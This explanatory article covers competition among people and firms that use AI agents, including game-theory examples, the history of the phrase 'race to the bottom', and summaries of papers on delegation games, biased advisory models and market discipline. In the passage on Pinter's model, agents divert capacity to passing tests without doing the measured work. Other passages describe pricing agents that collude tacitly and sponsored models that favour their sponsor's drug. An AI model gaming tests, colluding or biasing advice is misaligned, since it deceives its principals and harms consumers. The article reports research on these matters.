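# Competition among people and firms that use AI agents, and how it can leave them collectively worse off

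## What a race to the bottom is, and what AI agents add to it

A race to the bottom is a form of competition in which each party gives up something it values to gain on its rivals, and the gains cancel because everybody does the same. The phrase most often describes governments that cut taxes or loosen labour and environmental rules to attract business. It also applies to shops, firms and job applicants, and some of them now leave part of the competing to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone, such as setting prices, placing orders or sending applications. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes agents built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) as running in a loop in which they plan a step, act, observe the outcome and repeat. An agent's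 principal is the person or firm it acts for.

An AI agent can serve a person or firm well and still leave them worse off if their rivals have agents that serve them equally well. Two cafés on the same street show how this can happen.

### Two cafés

Each café earns its owner 300 a day. Each owner has an AI agent that studies the till records, recommends opening hours and, with the owner's approval, changes the posted hours and the staff rota. Staying open late costs a café 30 a day in wages and electricity. It also takes 80 a day in income from the café across the street, because some customers like to come in the evening. Customers don't drink more coffee overall.

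| | Café B closes early | Café B opens late |
|---|---|---|
| **Café A closes early** | A earns 300, B earns 300 | A earns 220, B earns 350 |
| **Café A opens late** | A earns 350, B earns 220 | A earns 270, B earns 270 |

If café B closes early, café A earns 300 a day by closing early too, or 300 − 30 + 80 = 350 by staying open late. If B stays open late, A loses 80 to it by closing early and earns 220. Staying open late would win back the 80 at a cost of 30, leaving A with 270. A earns 50 more by staying open late in both cases, so its agent advises doing so. Game theorists call a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do a dominant strategy. B's agent has the same figures and gives the same advice. Both owners follow it, and each earns 270 a day, 30 less than before.

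An auditor checking either agent's work would find nothing to correct. Each agent's preferences fully match its own principal's (individual alignment), but the two agents' preferences conflict (a lack of collective alignment). Theorists use the term "delegation games" for games in which agents play and their principals bear the results.

The pair of late openings is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An owner who went back to early closing would drop from 270 to 220. A Nash equilibrium need not be harmful or rest on dominant strategies. For example, everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, because each driver does best to drive on the left as long as everyone else does. The café equilibrium is harmful because of an externality, an effect of one party's choice on others that the party does not take into account. A gains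 80 at B's expense, but A considers only its own gain. Each late opening reduces the cafés' combined income by 30, from 600 to 570 and then to 540.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party has a dominant strategy, but all would do better if none followed it. The name comes from a story about two partners in crime held in separate cells. If both keep silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves two; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves three. Confessing is the dominant strategy because it gives each prisoner a shorter sentence whatever the other does, so both confess and each serves two years.

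The café figures assume fixed prices and a fixed number of shops, and economists who relax those assumptions have reached quite different results. *Shopping Hours and Price Competition*, by Inderst and Irmen, models two retailers that can use longer hours to set themselves apart. If shoppers' time is valuable enough, one shop stays open longer than the other, the two compete less on price, and both end up better off while customers pay more. *Liberalization of opening hours with free entry*, by Wenzel, lets new shops enter the market and finds that competition produces too many shops and too few opening hours, so legal limits on hours make matters worse. Neither model rules out the café race, but both show that it depends heavily on the assumption that late hours bring in nothing except the neighbour's customers.

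Data from actual shops support part of this account. According to *Competitive proximity and opening hours in Finland's pharmacy market* (2026), pharmacies generally keep shorter hours when their nearest competitor is further away. *Time as a strategic variable* reports that Austrian petrol stations also tend to open longer where competition is stronger. The Austrian findings contradict the popular belief that one firm's longer hours force its competitors to lengthen theirs. The café example doesn't depend on that belief, because opening late is worth 50 to a café owner whether or not the rival does it. We can't tell from opening hours alone whether the pharmacies and petrol stations are worse off for their long hours.

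### Where the phrase comes from

The idea is much older than AI. Histories of the phrase usually begin with Brandeis's argument in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis (Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee)* (1933). The US Supreme Court had voted six to three to strike down a Florida tax that rose with the number of stores in a chain. Brandeis defended the tax by describing how American states came to give up their limits on corporations.

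Those limits had once been strict. Until 1881 no business corporation in New York could have more than $2 million of capital. Then smaller states, eager for the fees, began to offer charters on easier terms. New Jersey became the first to let corporations in general hold shares in other corporations, and companies moved their legal home there. New York loosened its law in 1890, and in 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the firm would otherwise have taken one from New Jersey. By 1904 the seven largest trusts in the country all had New Jersey charters. Brandeis wrote that the race "was one not of diligence but of laxity." In his account, the big industrial states had come to see their restrictions as futile rather than wrong, since any company could avoid them by incorporating elsewhere.

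Scholars have disagreed about whether particular competitions are races to the bottom. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary applied the metaphor to Delaware, by then the leading state for incorporation, and called for national standards of corporate governance. Other scholars saw the same competition as a race to efficiency. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that both sides are mistaken because the pressure on Delaware comes chiefly from the federal government, which can take over any issue that becomes important enough. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has called the race to the bottom among countries a myth, arguing in part that governments answer to voters as well as to capital.

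The German economist Wolfgang Stützel called this pattern the *Konkurrenzparadoxon*, or paradox of competition. A standard example is shop opening hours. Suppose the law allows shops to stay open two hours longer. A single shop that does so pays more in wages but gains more in sales. Once all shops do it, customers divide among them as before, but the shops still pay the extra wages. Detergent advertising works the same way if households buy a fixed amount of detergent. Stützel thought the paradox came from confusing what is true for each party individually with what is true for all of them together. Any one country can achieve an export surplus by exporting more, but all countries can't do so at once, because the world's exports equal the world's imports. Similarly, either café can raise its income by opening late, but they can't both do so together.

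In China, a related debate concerns *neijuan*, or "involution", which means excessive and self-defeating competition for limited resources and opportunities. The term is applied to people who work ever harder to keep the same position, and to firms that overproduce and then fight price wars. The two cases differ because buyers gain from a price war, while it is less obvious who gains when everyone works longer for the same prize.

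### What AI agents could change

Competing café owners can make each other's evenings worse without any software. If AI agents matter to a race to the bottom, it is because they change the quantities it depends on.

How quickly a rival responds affects how much a café gains by changing its hours. Suppose both cafés close early, and one starts staying open late. It earns 50 a day more than before until the rival does the same, and 30 a day less afterwards. If the rival's owner needs thirty days to notice and rearrange the staff, the first café gains 1,500, which its later losses cancel out by day 80. If the rival's agent responds overnight, the first café gains only 50 and loses it by the third day. Faster reactions can therefore either speed up the race or discourage it. Agents that maximise each day's income will bring both owners down to 270 a day almost at once. Agents that weigh income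 over the following weeks, and expect the rival to match them, have a reason to keep closing early.

Both owners would welcome that restraint over opening hours, but restraint over prices is tacit collusion, which keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Reid and colleagues give an invented example of an online marketplace in which each seller's agent learns, over many adjustments, that rivals match every price cut and often follow a price rise. Prices settle well above the competitive level, and customers pay more. Faster agents therefore do not always make competition fiercer.

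A fall in the cost of trying to get ahead can start a race that the higher cost had prevented. If opening late cost 90 a day instead of 30, it would lose money for whoever tried it, so both cafés would close early and keep their 300. If software then cut the cost to 30, each owner would sensibly open late, and each would end the day with 270. If the cost fell all the way to 5, both would still open late but lose only 5 each. The loss is greatest when opening late is only just worthwhile. At a cost of 79, both would do it and each would be left with 221. A fall in cost may therefore make a race worse or milder, depending on where the cost starts and ends. When people can repeat the attempt, as with job applications or bids for freelance work, they may send so many more that total effort rises even though each one takes less. Economists study that problem with models of contests, in which everyone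 puts in effort but only the winner gets the prize.

Agents can also work around the clock. Café owners have to sleep, which limits how much they compete even without an agreement between them. That limit may disappear for a business that software can run unattended. An agent can answer enquiries, change prices or place bids at three in the morning, and a rival without one loses the customers who are awake then. The principals may also have less chance to step in. Reid and colleagues' risk factors include agents that act faster than people can review their actions.

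Another problem is that agents working independently can still respond to the same signal with the same action, as Reid and colleagues describe. In their example, many consumers have agents that shop for insurance or energy. One seller lowers its price slightly, the agents all switch to it, the seller raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next seller. This example is hypothetical, and it does not require the agents to share a model. If a few models power most agents, the agents' actions should be even more alike. For example, a hundred café owners who ask the same model which evening has the fewest competitors open may all get the answer "Thursday", and if they all open then, each will face more competitors than expected.

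If the two cafés used identical agents, they would always choose the same hours, so the only possible results would be 300 each if both close early and 270 each if both stay open late. An agent that took this into account would recommend closing early, but one that treated the rival's choice as given would recommend staying open late, for the reasons in the table. Identical agents could therefore end the race or lock it in, depending on how the model reasons, which can't be predicted from theory alone.

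A principal who dislikes the result gains little by reining in a single agent. The café owner who does so earns 220. Reid and colleagues make the same argument about shared resources. Their example is an organisation whose agents share a daily pool of credits for an online service. No agent has an incentive to save credits, so the pool runs out long before the daily reset and even the frugal agents have to stop work. Reid and colleagues also argue that organisations that configure their agents for restraint soon lose out to those that do not, so limits have to come from rules that bind all participants. They cite older research on commons such as fisheries and pastures, which can survive where there is monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated penalties.

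### Who bears the loss

Between them the café owners are down 60 a day. Whether anyone else should mind depends on where the 60 has gone.

Suppose the cafés compete on price instead of hours. Each sells 150 cups a day at a margin (price minus cost, per unit sold) of 2, so each earns 300, as before. Both agents recommend a price cut of 0.20 to win customers from across the street. Neither café wins any, the margin falls to 1.80, and each owner earns 270, the same as in the late-opening race. But this time the 60 that the two owners lose goes to their customers, as a rise in consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they pay). This transfer from sellers to buyers is much of what people want from competition. An owner may still call the price cutting ruinous, as supporters of chain-store taxes in the 1920s and 1930s said of the chains, but a law against it would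 take the 60 back from the customers.

When the cafés open late, the 60 a day goes on labour and electricity. If no customer cares whether the coffee comes at three or at nine, the effort is wasted and nobody gains, since the staff give up their evenings for their wages. Other examples are detergent advertising and a hundred applicants who each spend twice as long applying for the same job. The line between this kind of competition and a price war is not sharp, because some customers probably do like a café that is open at nine. If the evening hours are worth more than 60 a day to them, they gain more than the owners lose.

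A race can also harm third parties, people who are neither competing nor buying. When neighbours cannot sleep above a café terrace, their lost sleep costs neither café owner anything, and both owners may even do well. In the history Brandeis described, New Jersey got its fees and the corporations got their freedom, while the public bore the harm he feared, concentrated economic power.

In tacit collusion, unlike in a price war, sellers gain and buyers lose, so the firms involved have no reason to complain. Reid and colleagues observe that most failures among interacting agents hurt the organisation that deployed the agents, whereas collusion typically benefits it at consumers' expense.

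## Formal results on loyal agents and poor joint outcomes

Both café agents are loyal and make no mistakes, yet both owners lose 30 a day. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows how large such losses can get, and which features of the agents they depend on, in a general class of games. The paper distinguishes failures of control, in which an agent does something its principal doesn't want, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents work badly together. Either kind can come from the agents' preferences or their competence, so there are four things to measure.

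### Two cars on two roads

In a delegation game, each agent acts for exactly one principal, and only the agents make choices. Each combination of choices gives a payoff to every agent and every principal. The agents' payoffs define the agent game, and the principals' payoffs define the principal game. The two games differ whenever an agent pursues something other than what its principal wants, such as sales instead of profit.

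In the running example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, A, and a beachfront road, B. A is worth 6 to a car and B is worth 2. If both cars take the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or by 2 on B. Suppose for now that each passenger has the same payoffs as their car, so the agent game and the principal game are the same.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
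|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

Route A is a dominant strategy because a car that takes it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes B. Both cars therefore take A and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they took different routes.

Unlike the café game, this game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the cars would get nothing if both avoided the motorway. If only one avoided it, the passenger sent along the beachfront would get 2, which is less than the 3 from sitting in the traffic jam. For both passengers to gain, they would have to take turns, or the one on the motorway would have to pay the other between 1 and 3.

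In the original version of the example, the first passenger prefers the beachfront. The passengers then have no conflict, because both do best with the first car on B and the second on A, which gives them 4 and 6. But the first car still prefers the motorway, so both cars take A and the passengers get 2 and 3, half the total they could have had. The whole loss comes from the first car pursuing the wrong goal.

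### The four measures

To put a number on individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first shift and rescale each set of payoffs to a common size, because payoffs have no natural scale (a café's income looks a hundred times larger in cents than in euros). The formula is then

IA = 1 − ½ · m(û − u),

where û stands for the principal's rescaled payoffs, u for the agent's, and m for a measure of how far apart they are. Identical preferences give 1 and opposite preferences give 0. In the worked example, m is the largest difference in any single outcome. When the first passenger prefers the beachfront, having that road to themselves has a rescaled value of 1 to them and −1/3 to their car. That difference of 4/3 is the largest, so the first car's individual alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The second car scores 5/6.

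Individual capability is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do. If a café's neighbour stays open late, the café can earn 220 or 270. An agent that tosses a coin earns 245 on average, halfway between the worst and the best reply, so its individual capability is 0.5. Formally it is 1 − ε, where ε is the smallest number for which the agent's payoff is at least

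worst + (1 − ε) · (best − worst).

A flawless agent has an ε of 0. If every agent falls short by no more than its own ε, the set of choices is an ε-Nash equilibrium, a looser version of the Nash equilibrium that allows for mistakes.

For collective alignment, the comparison is with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total payoff:

CA = 1 − (weighted average of m(μ − uᵢ) over all agents i).

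Here μ stands for the imaginary agent's rescaled payoffs and uᵢ for those of agent i, and agents with more at stake get more weight. The measure equals 1 only if all agents have identical preferences. It is 1/3 for the car game and 0 for the two cafés, because the best outcome for either café owner is the worst for the other. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues instead measure distance by adding up squared differences. That method gives 0.35 for the cars and 0.03 for the cafés, so both methods rank the cars higher.

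Collective capability builds on an older idea, the price of anarchy, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou. The price of anarchy compares the best total the parties could reach with the total in the worst Nash equilibrium, usually as a ratio. The ratio is 600/540, or about 1.11, for the cafés and 8/6, or about 1.33, for the cars. Selfish choices therefore harm the passengers proportionally more than the café owners.

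Agents with a collective capability of CC reach an average payoff of at least

w(ε) + CC · (w* − w(0)),

where w* is the best possible average, w(0) is the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and w(ε) is the average in the worst ε-Nash equilibrium. For flawless café agents, w(ε) and w(0) are both 270 and w* is 300. If they settle on late opening every day, their collective capability is 0. If they take turns, so that one café opens late each day, the owners average 285 and the figure is 0.5. It is 1 if both close early. It makes no difference to the measure whether the agents manage this through contracts, messages or habit.

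### How large the losses can be

Lemma 2 bears most directly on loyal agents. For any positive number x, however small, there is a game between two perfectly capable agents, each perfectly aligned with its principal, in whose only Nash equilibrium the principals lose a share 1 − x of what is at stake. The amount at stake is the difference between the average payoff if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once and the average if everyone got their worst.

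The proof is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 1. If both agents cooperate, each principal gets 1 − x/2. If both defect, each gets x/2. If only one defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. With x = 0.02, each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. Whatever the other agent does, defecting gains an agent's own principal 0.01 and loses the other principal 0.99. Both agents therefore defect, and each principal ends up 0.98 worse off than if both had cooperated. The proof assumes that the agents are loyal and flawless, so improving either quality could not help.

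Lemma 2 shows that such games exist but not that they are common. The losses in the examples so far are much smaller. On the same scale, the café owners lose 30 out of 130, or 23 per cent, and the passengers lose 1 out of 6, or 17 per cent.

Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma to show that even agents with nearly the same preferences can end up with close to the worst joint outcome. In the usual version, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value between 2 and 100. It pays both of them the lower of the two claims, plus 2 for whoever made the lower claim and minus 2 for the other. If both claim 100, both get 100. But a traveller who claims 99 when the other claims 100 gets 101, so both have a reason to claim 99, then 98, and so on down to 2. The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they want almost the same thing, yet the only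 Nash equilibrium leaves them with 2 each. In the formal version, collective alignment and the share lost both approach 1 as the number of possible claims grows.

### A limit on the losses

Sourbut and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the principals can lose compared with their best possible average payoff. In simplified notation, it is

loss ≤ misalignment + r · [(w(0) − w(ε)) + (1 − CC) · (w* − w(0))] + R.

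The first term grows with the gap between each agent's preferences and its principal's. Inside the square brackets, w(0) − w(ε) is the damage the agents' own mistakes can do, and the rest is the part of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents fail to secure. The factor r converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs. For the cafés, r is 1, misalignment and mistakes are both zero, and CC is 0, so the formula gives 300 − 270 = 30, which is exactly what each owner loses.

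The remainder R covers unequal weighting of the principals' interests, which can shortchange one of them even when the agents are loyal, competent and cooperative. Suppose the two café agents cooperate by maximising the sum of their payoffs, but one counts in euros and the other in cents. The second café's payoffs will then almost entirely determine the sum. Each agent still ranks the outcomes just as its owner does, so both are perfectly aligned. The outcome is also efficient, since neither owner could gain without the other losing, but it may be far from the best total for the owners.

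The limit for collective alignment applies to the gap between the ideal, in which everybody gets their favourite outcome, and the best that is actually possible. In the car game, the ideal is 6 each and the best possible average is 4, a gap of 2. The formula allows a gap of at most 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2, so the gap again equals the limit. More skilful agents couldn't close it, because only one car can have the motorway to itself.

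To test these limits, the researchers generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each, set three of the measures to 0.9 and varied the fourth. For each value of the fourth, they drew 25 games, picked the outcomes that the agents' capabilities allowed, and averaged the principals' payoffs over them. The principals did better as any of the four measures rose, and low collective alignment limited their payoffs even when the other three measures were close to ideal. Runs with up to a thousand outcomes per game showed the same pattern, although the limits became looser.

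No AI agents took part in these experiments. The researchers selected outcomes by the total payoff that their definitions allow at each level of capability, so the finding that capability helps follows partly from that choice. A second set of tests asked whether an observer could recover the measures from samples of play. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, which depends on what the agents could have achieved with other choices. An observer who sees the agents only together, or only alone, can't separate individual from collective capability.

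### When better agents make things worse

The agents' mistakes add to the principals' losses in the formula, but they raise the owners' earnings in the café game. If both agents toss a coin every day, the four combinations of opening hours are equally likely and each owner averages (300 + 350 + 220 + 270) / 4 = 285 a day, compared with 270 when the agents make no mistakes.

At every level of competence, both owners earn more if both agents make more mistakes. Suppose each agent recommends late opening with probability p, which is also its individual capability, since late opening is always the better reply. Each owner then expects to earn 300 − 30p a day, because late evenings cost money and the customers won and lost cancel out. If both agents always gave the wrong advice, each owner would earn 300. Yet each owner has good reason to want a better agent, because replacing a coin-tossing agent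 with a flawless one brings the buyer 25 a day, while costing the café across the street 40.

In the car game, by contrast, more competent agents help their principals. Coin-tossing cars give their passengers an average of 2.75, less than the 3 that flawless cars achieve, because a quarter of the time both cars end up on the beachfront and their passengers get nothing. Whether more competent agents help or harm their principals thus depends on the game.

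Sourbut and colleagues observe that individual irrationality can never raise the agents' worst-case welfare. The café figures are consistent with this, since an agent that is liable to make mistakes may happen to make none, so the worst case remains 270 even though the average goes up. In other games, small mistakes can be ruinous. They construct a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives every agent its best possible payoff. If each agent settles for slightly less than the best reply to the other's choice, both can end up close to the worst payoff in the game.

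Testing one agent at a time would miss these effects. Ranking café agents by the quality of their advice would give the exact reverse of ranking them by how much they earn for their owners when everyone uses the same kind. For a similar reason, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) call for simulations and benchmarks that assess agents in interaction in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, a position paper that draws mainly on social science.

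### Disloyal agents that serve their user well

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that even disloyal AI agents can produce good results for a user who gets advice from several with different biases.

In the paper's example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. There are three drugs, each made by a different company with its own model. Every model is designed to favour the treatment that is best for the patient, but it also gets a bonus of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug, so no single model is trustworthy. But when the three models' payoffs are averaged, the bonus is 0.1 whichever drug the doctor chooses. Because that bonus is the same for every drug, the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

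The general condition is that some weighted average of the models' payoffs, with nonnegative weights and a constant added, is within an error ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world. Geometrically, the user's interests must lie in or near the convex hull of the models' interests, which is the set of all such weighted averages. The user doesn't need to know the weights, or even that they exist.

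Each provider first commits to a way of conversing, for example by releasing a fixed model. In the simplest version of the theory, the user then evaluates all the models and picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium her expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that she gets less than that. Any provider could then win her over by offering the same conversation as a perfectly aligned model. In a Nash equilibrium no provider gains from such a switch, so each provider's payoff is at least as high in the equilibrium as it would be after switching. Any weighted average of the providers' payoffs is therefore also at least as high in the equilibrium. One such average closely matches the user's own payoff, so she can't be much worse off in the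 equilibrium either, which contradicts the assumption. The error ε counts twice because the average approximates her payoff in both outcomes.

Two other versions let the user consult all the models. If she could learn exactly which action is best from a perfectly aligned model, the same limit of 2ε applies. If she could only get estimates from it, further errors can make the guarantee very weak. In one theorem, the user and the models exchange honest estimates over many rounds. With two possible actions and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to reduce the error in those estimates to 0.1. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

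### How demanding the condition is

Collina and colleagues describe their condition as much weaker than the alignment of any single model, and easier to satisfy as more models become available. Independent errors are one way to meet it. If every developer aims at the user's interests and misses in a random direction, the errors tend to average out. The paper includes a formula for how many models are enough. With ten possible actions, ten states of the world and 95 per cent confidence, an ε of 0.1 requires about 415 models, and the user could still lose up to 0.2. Halving that loss requires about 1,660 models. The researchers name six companies as examples of providers. For six models, the formula gives an ε of 0.83, which guarantees nothing because payoffs range only from 0 to 1.

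These numbers are sufficient with equal weights, but fewer models could be enough with well-chosen weights. The independence assumption is the more serious problem, because developers who train on similar data with similar methods will probably make similar errors, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share.

The same goes for a shared interest. Suppose the doctor can also recommend exercise, which no company sells. The average bonus is still 0.1 for each of the three drugs, but it is 0 for exercise, so the best available ε is 0.05 and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.1. A loss close to that can occur. If the three companies each get a third of the prescriptions, their bonuses are worth 0.1 to each of them on average. If exercise would be better for the patients by 0.09, none of the companies gains by switching to honest advice. Competition offsets the companies' preferences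 for their own drugs, but they still have a common interest in selling drugs.

Experiments give the condition some support. Collina and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that described an ordinary person, and treated the scores as the user's interests. They then collected scores for the same scenarios from 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted combination of these had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single version. For film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average rating, the reduction was 71 to 75 per cent, depending on the type of weighting. Simple averages did badly, and for films they were worse than the best single version. A third test used opinion surveys answered by real people and nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models' answers again came closer to the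 people's answers than any one model did.

All three tests measure the average error, while the theorems depend on the largest error for any action in any state. A combination can be accurate on most films and far off on a few. In the moral scenarios, the user and her advisers were the same model under different prompts, which makes a close fit easier to achieve.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small made-up markets, with five or six providers and at most nine actions, and for one based on the film ratings. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and in most cases did clearly better with two providers than with one. The researchers acknowledge that real providers may not find these equilibria, which are hard to compute, and that real users may not draw the right conclusions from the models' answers.

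For races to the bottom, the model's most important restriction is that it has only one user, or many users who all want the same thing. AI providers compete to influence users, but users don't compete with each other. If each café owner consulted several biased AI systems and competition among the providers worked perfectly, each owner would get advice as good as a perfectly aligned agent's, which is to stay open late. Competition between AI providers can therefore substitute for individual alignment, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the owners.

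### Prices as a check on disloyal agents

Markets might also restrain disloyal agents through prices. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which every firm's agent has the same flaw. Each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity, which its agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing what the tests are meant to measure. The agent cares about both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

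In symbols, the agent chooses the diverted amount b to maximise

m · Π(A − b) + f(b),

where A is the firm's AI capacity, Π is the profit from the capacity left for useful work, and f is the score from the unauthorised task, which rises with b at a diminishing rate. The factor m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after a possible disaster, a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. The more capacity all agents divert, the likelier the disaster.

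The price-discipline channel works through wages. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with and want to hire fewer people. If the number of workers is fixed, wages fall. Cheaper labour makes useful AI more profitable at the margin, so each agent has a stronger reason to put capacity back into useful work.

To illustrate how strong this discipline can be, suppose that output rises by 0.5 per cent for every extra 1 per cent of labour and by 0.4 per cent for every extra 1 per cent of useful AI. If useful AI falls by half and wages stay the same, the marginal return on useful AI rises by 15 per cent. If wages adjust, the marginal return rises by 52 per cent, but workers' wages fall by 24 per cent.

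The aggregate-risk channel has the opposite effect. A disaster would reduce profits, but Pinter assumes that it leaves the agent's score on the unauthorised task unchanged. As diversion makes a disaster more likely, useful work becomes less attractive by comparison. To continue the example, suppose that halving useful AI raises the probability of disaster from 10 to 60 per cent. If a disaster destroys half of output, m falls from 0.95 to 0.70, and the return on useful work is still 12 per cent higher than before. If it destroys nine tenths, m falls from 0.91 to 0.46 and the return is 23 per cent lower than before, so diversion leads to more diversion.

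The economy can then have more than one equilibrium. In one, agents divert little and both profits and consumption are high. In another, each agent diverts a lot because it expects little from useful work when all the others divert a lot too. To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion, though their adverse scenarios imply much greater losses. These values are language models' opinions about a stylised economy and aren't based on measurements.

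Firms in this model can also enter something like the café race when they choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner foresees what their own agent will do but treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed. When all firms expand, the risk of disaster grows and wages rise, which weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work. Under certain conditions, people would therefore be better off if all firms cut their capacity slightly, but no firm has a reason to do so alone.

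With two sectors, the conclusion can reverse. In Pinter's example, one sector makes software, the other makes consumer devices, and buyers need both. More AI capacity in the device sector means more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The agents in software firms then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion can fall even though it rises in the device sector. In this case, the market installs too little AI capacity for devices. A small charge on capacity in one sector makes people better off, while a charge in the other makes them worse off. The effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

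Firms could also pay to check what their agents do. If they all check more without changing their AI capacity, more of that capacity goes into useful work, so they want more employees and wages rise. The higher wages make useful work less profitable, and part of the improvement is lost. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still make people better off, because it lowers diversion and the risk of disaster without reducing useful production.

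## Models of prices and profit margins

In the first section's price war, each café cut its price by 0.20 and then stopped, although the arithmetic didn't require it. If both cafés sell the same coffee, the standard model of price competition predicts that they will keep cutting until they have no margin left.

### Identical goods and the cost of comparing

Suppose either café could serve the whole street, and customers always buy where coffee is cheaper. If A's agent cuts the original price by 0.01, A sells all 300 cups a day at a margin of 1.99 and earns 597 instead of 300, while B earns nothing. B's agent then does best to undercut A by 0.01, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price equals cost. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate all profit. Anderson and Renault (2016), in *Firm pricing with consumer search*, list several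 conditions under which this result can fail: products differ, rivals meet repeatedly, or a seller's unit costs rise with output.

The paradox also requires buyers to know both prices. In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond showed that when buyers have to search for prices, even a small search cost can push prices up to the monopoly level. Suppose customers learn a café's price only at the counter, would pay up to 5 more than the coffee costs to make, and would cross the street only to save at least 0.10. If both cafés have a margin of 2, A can raise its margin to 2.05 without losing customers, because nobody will cross the street to save 0.05. B can do the same, and both can keep making small increases until their margins reach 5, the most a monopolist could charge. Customers then have no reason to compare, since both cafés charge the same. *Consumer Search Costs and Market Performance* (Davis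 and Holt, 1996) tested this prediction in laboratory markets and found that search costs tended to raise prices, but not consistently to the monopoly level.

Later models include some buyers who can compare prices without effort or expense. In one that goes back to the economist Hal Varian, buyers called shoppers see every price, while captive buyers see only one. A captive buyer who uses an AI agent to check every offer becomes a shopper.

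Take two sellers with no costs and 100 buyers who would each pay up to 10. A seller can always ignore the shoppers and charge its own captive buyers 10. Competition for the shoppers pushes its profit down to what it would earn that way, but no further. A rival could undercut any fixed price, so sellers vary their prices unpredictably, much as shops hold sales. The lowest price worth charging is

10 · γ / (γ + σ),

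where γ is the number of captive buyers per seller and σ is the number of shoppers. The formula for the full range of prices, which Anderson and Renault derive, gives these averages:

| Shoppers among 100 buyers | Lowest price | Average price for shoppers | Average price for captive buyers | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.67 | 7.56 | 8.11 | 400 |
| 50 | 3.33 | 4.51 | 5.49 | 250 |
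| 80 | 1.11 | 1.81 | 2.75 | 100 |

As more buyers get agents, those without one pay less too, because each seller charges everyone the same price. Adding sellers, however, would make captive buyers pay more. Each seller would be less likely to be the cheapest, so it would more often charge its captive buyers a high price instead of competing for shoppers. With 80 shoppers and four sellers instead of two, shoppers would pay 1.38 on average and captive buyers 4.49.

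If products differ, free comparison doesn't remove the whole margin. Ellison, in *Consumer Search*, a set of lecture slides, works through a market with two sellers whose products suit different tastes. The margin is

t / (2 − √(2s/t)),

where t is how much worse the least suitable product is than a perfect one, and s is the cost of checking a second seller. With t = 4 and s = 0.5, the margin is 2.67. If an agent cuts s to zero, the margin falls to 2 and stays there.

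### Models of AI shopping agents

AI agents can make search both easier and more thorough, and the two improvements can affect prices differently. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hiring a caterer. An agent can contact more caterers for the same effort, and it can also ask whether a menu suits a guest with a dietary restriction. In a version of the paper's model where sellers set prices and all the sellers still in the market are equally good, easier search never makes buyers worse off, but more thorough search sometimes does. If six caterers seem suitable, they have to compete on price, but if the agent's questions rule out five of them, the sixth can charge more.

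Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, also find that AI can raise or lower prices. They model a market with three products, one each of high, middle and low quality. A platform hosts two of them and earns a commission on those sales. Without AI, buyers see only those two and give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. An AI assistant shows each buyer the two of the three products that suit them best, and the buyer chooses. An AI agent picks the best product itself and asks the buyer for approval.

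If the platform hosts the high- and low-quality products, the assistant introduces a close substitute and both hosted prices fall. If it hosts the high- and middle-quality products, both prices can rise. Some buyers see the middle-quality product beside a better one and others see it beside a cheaper one, but its seller can charge only one price. Cutting that price to win the second group would mean earning less on every sale to the first, so the seller may keep its price high and not compete for the second group. Letting an agent make the entire choice can also raise prices, because the agent gives full weight to differences in quality that human buyers had underrated. This makes a cheap, poor product less of a threat to the better ones.

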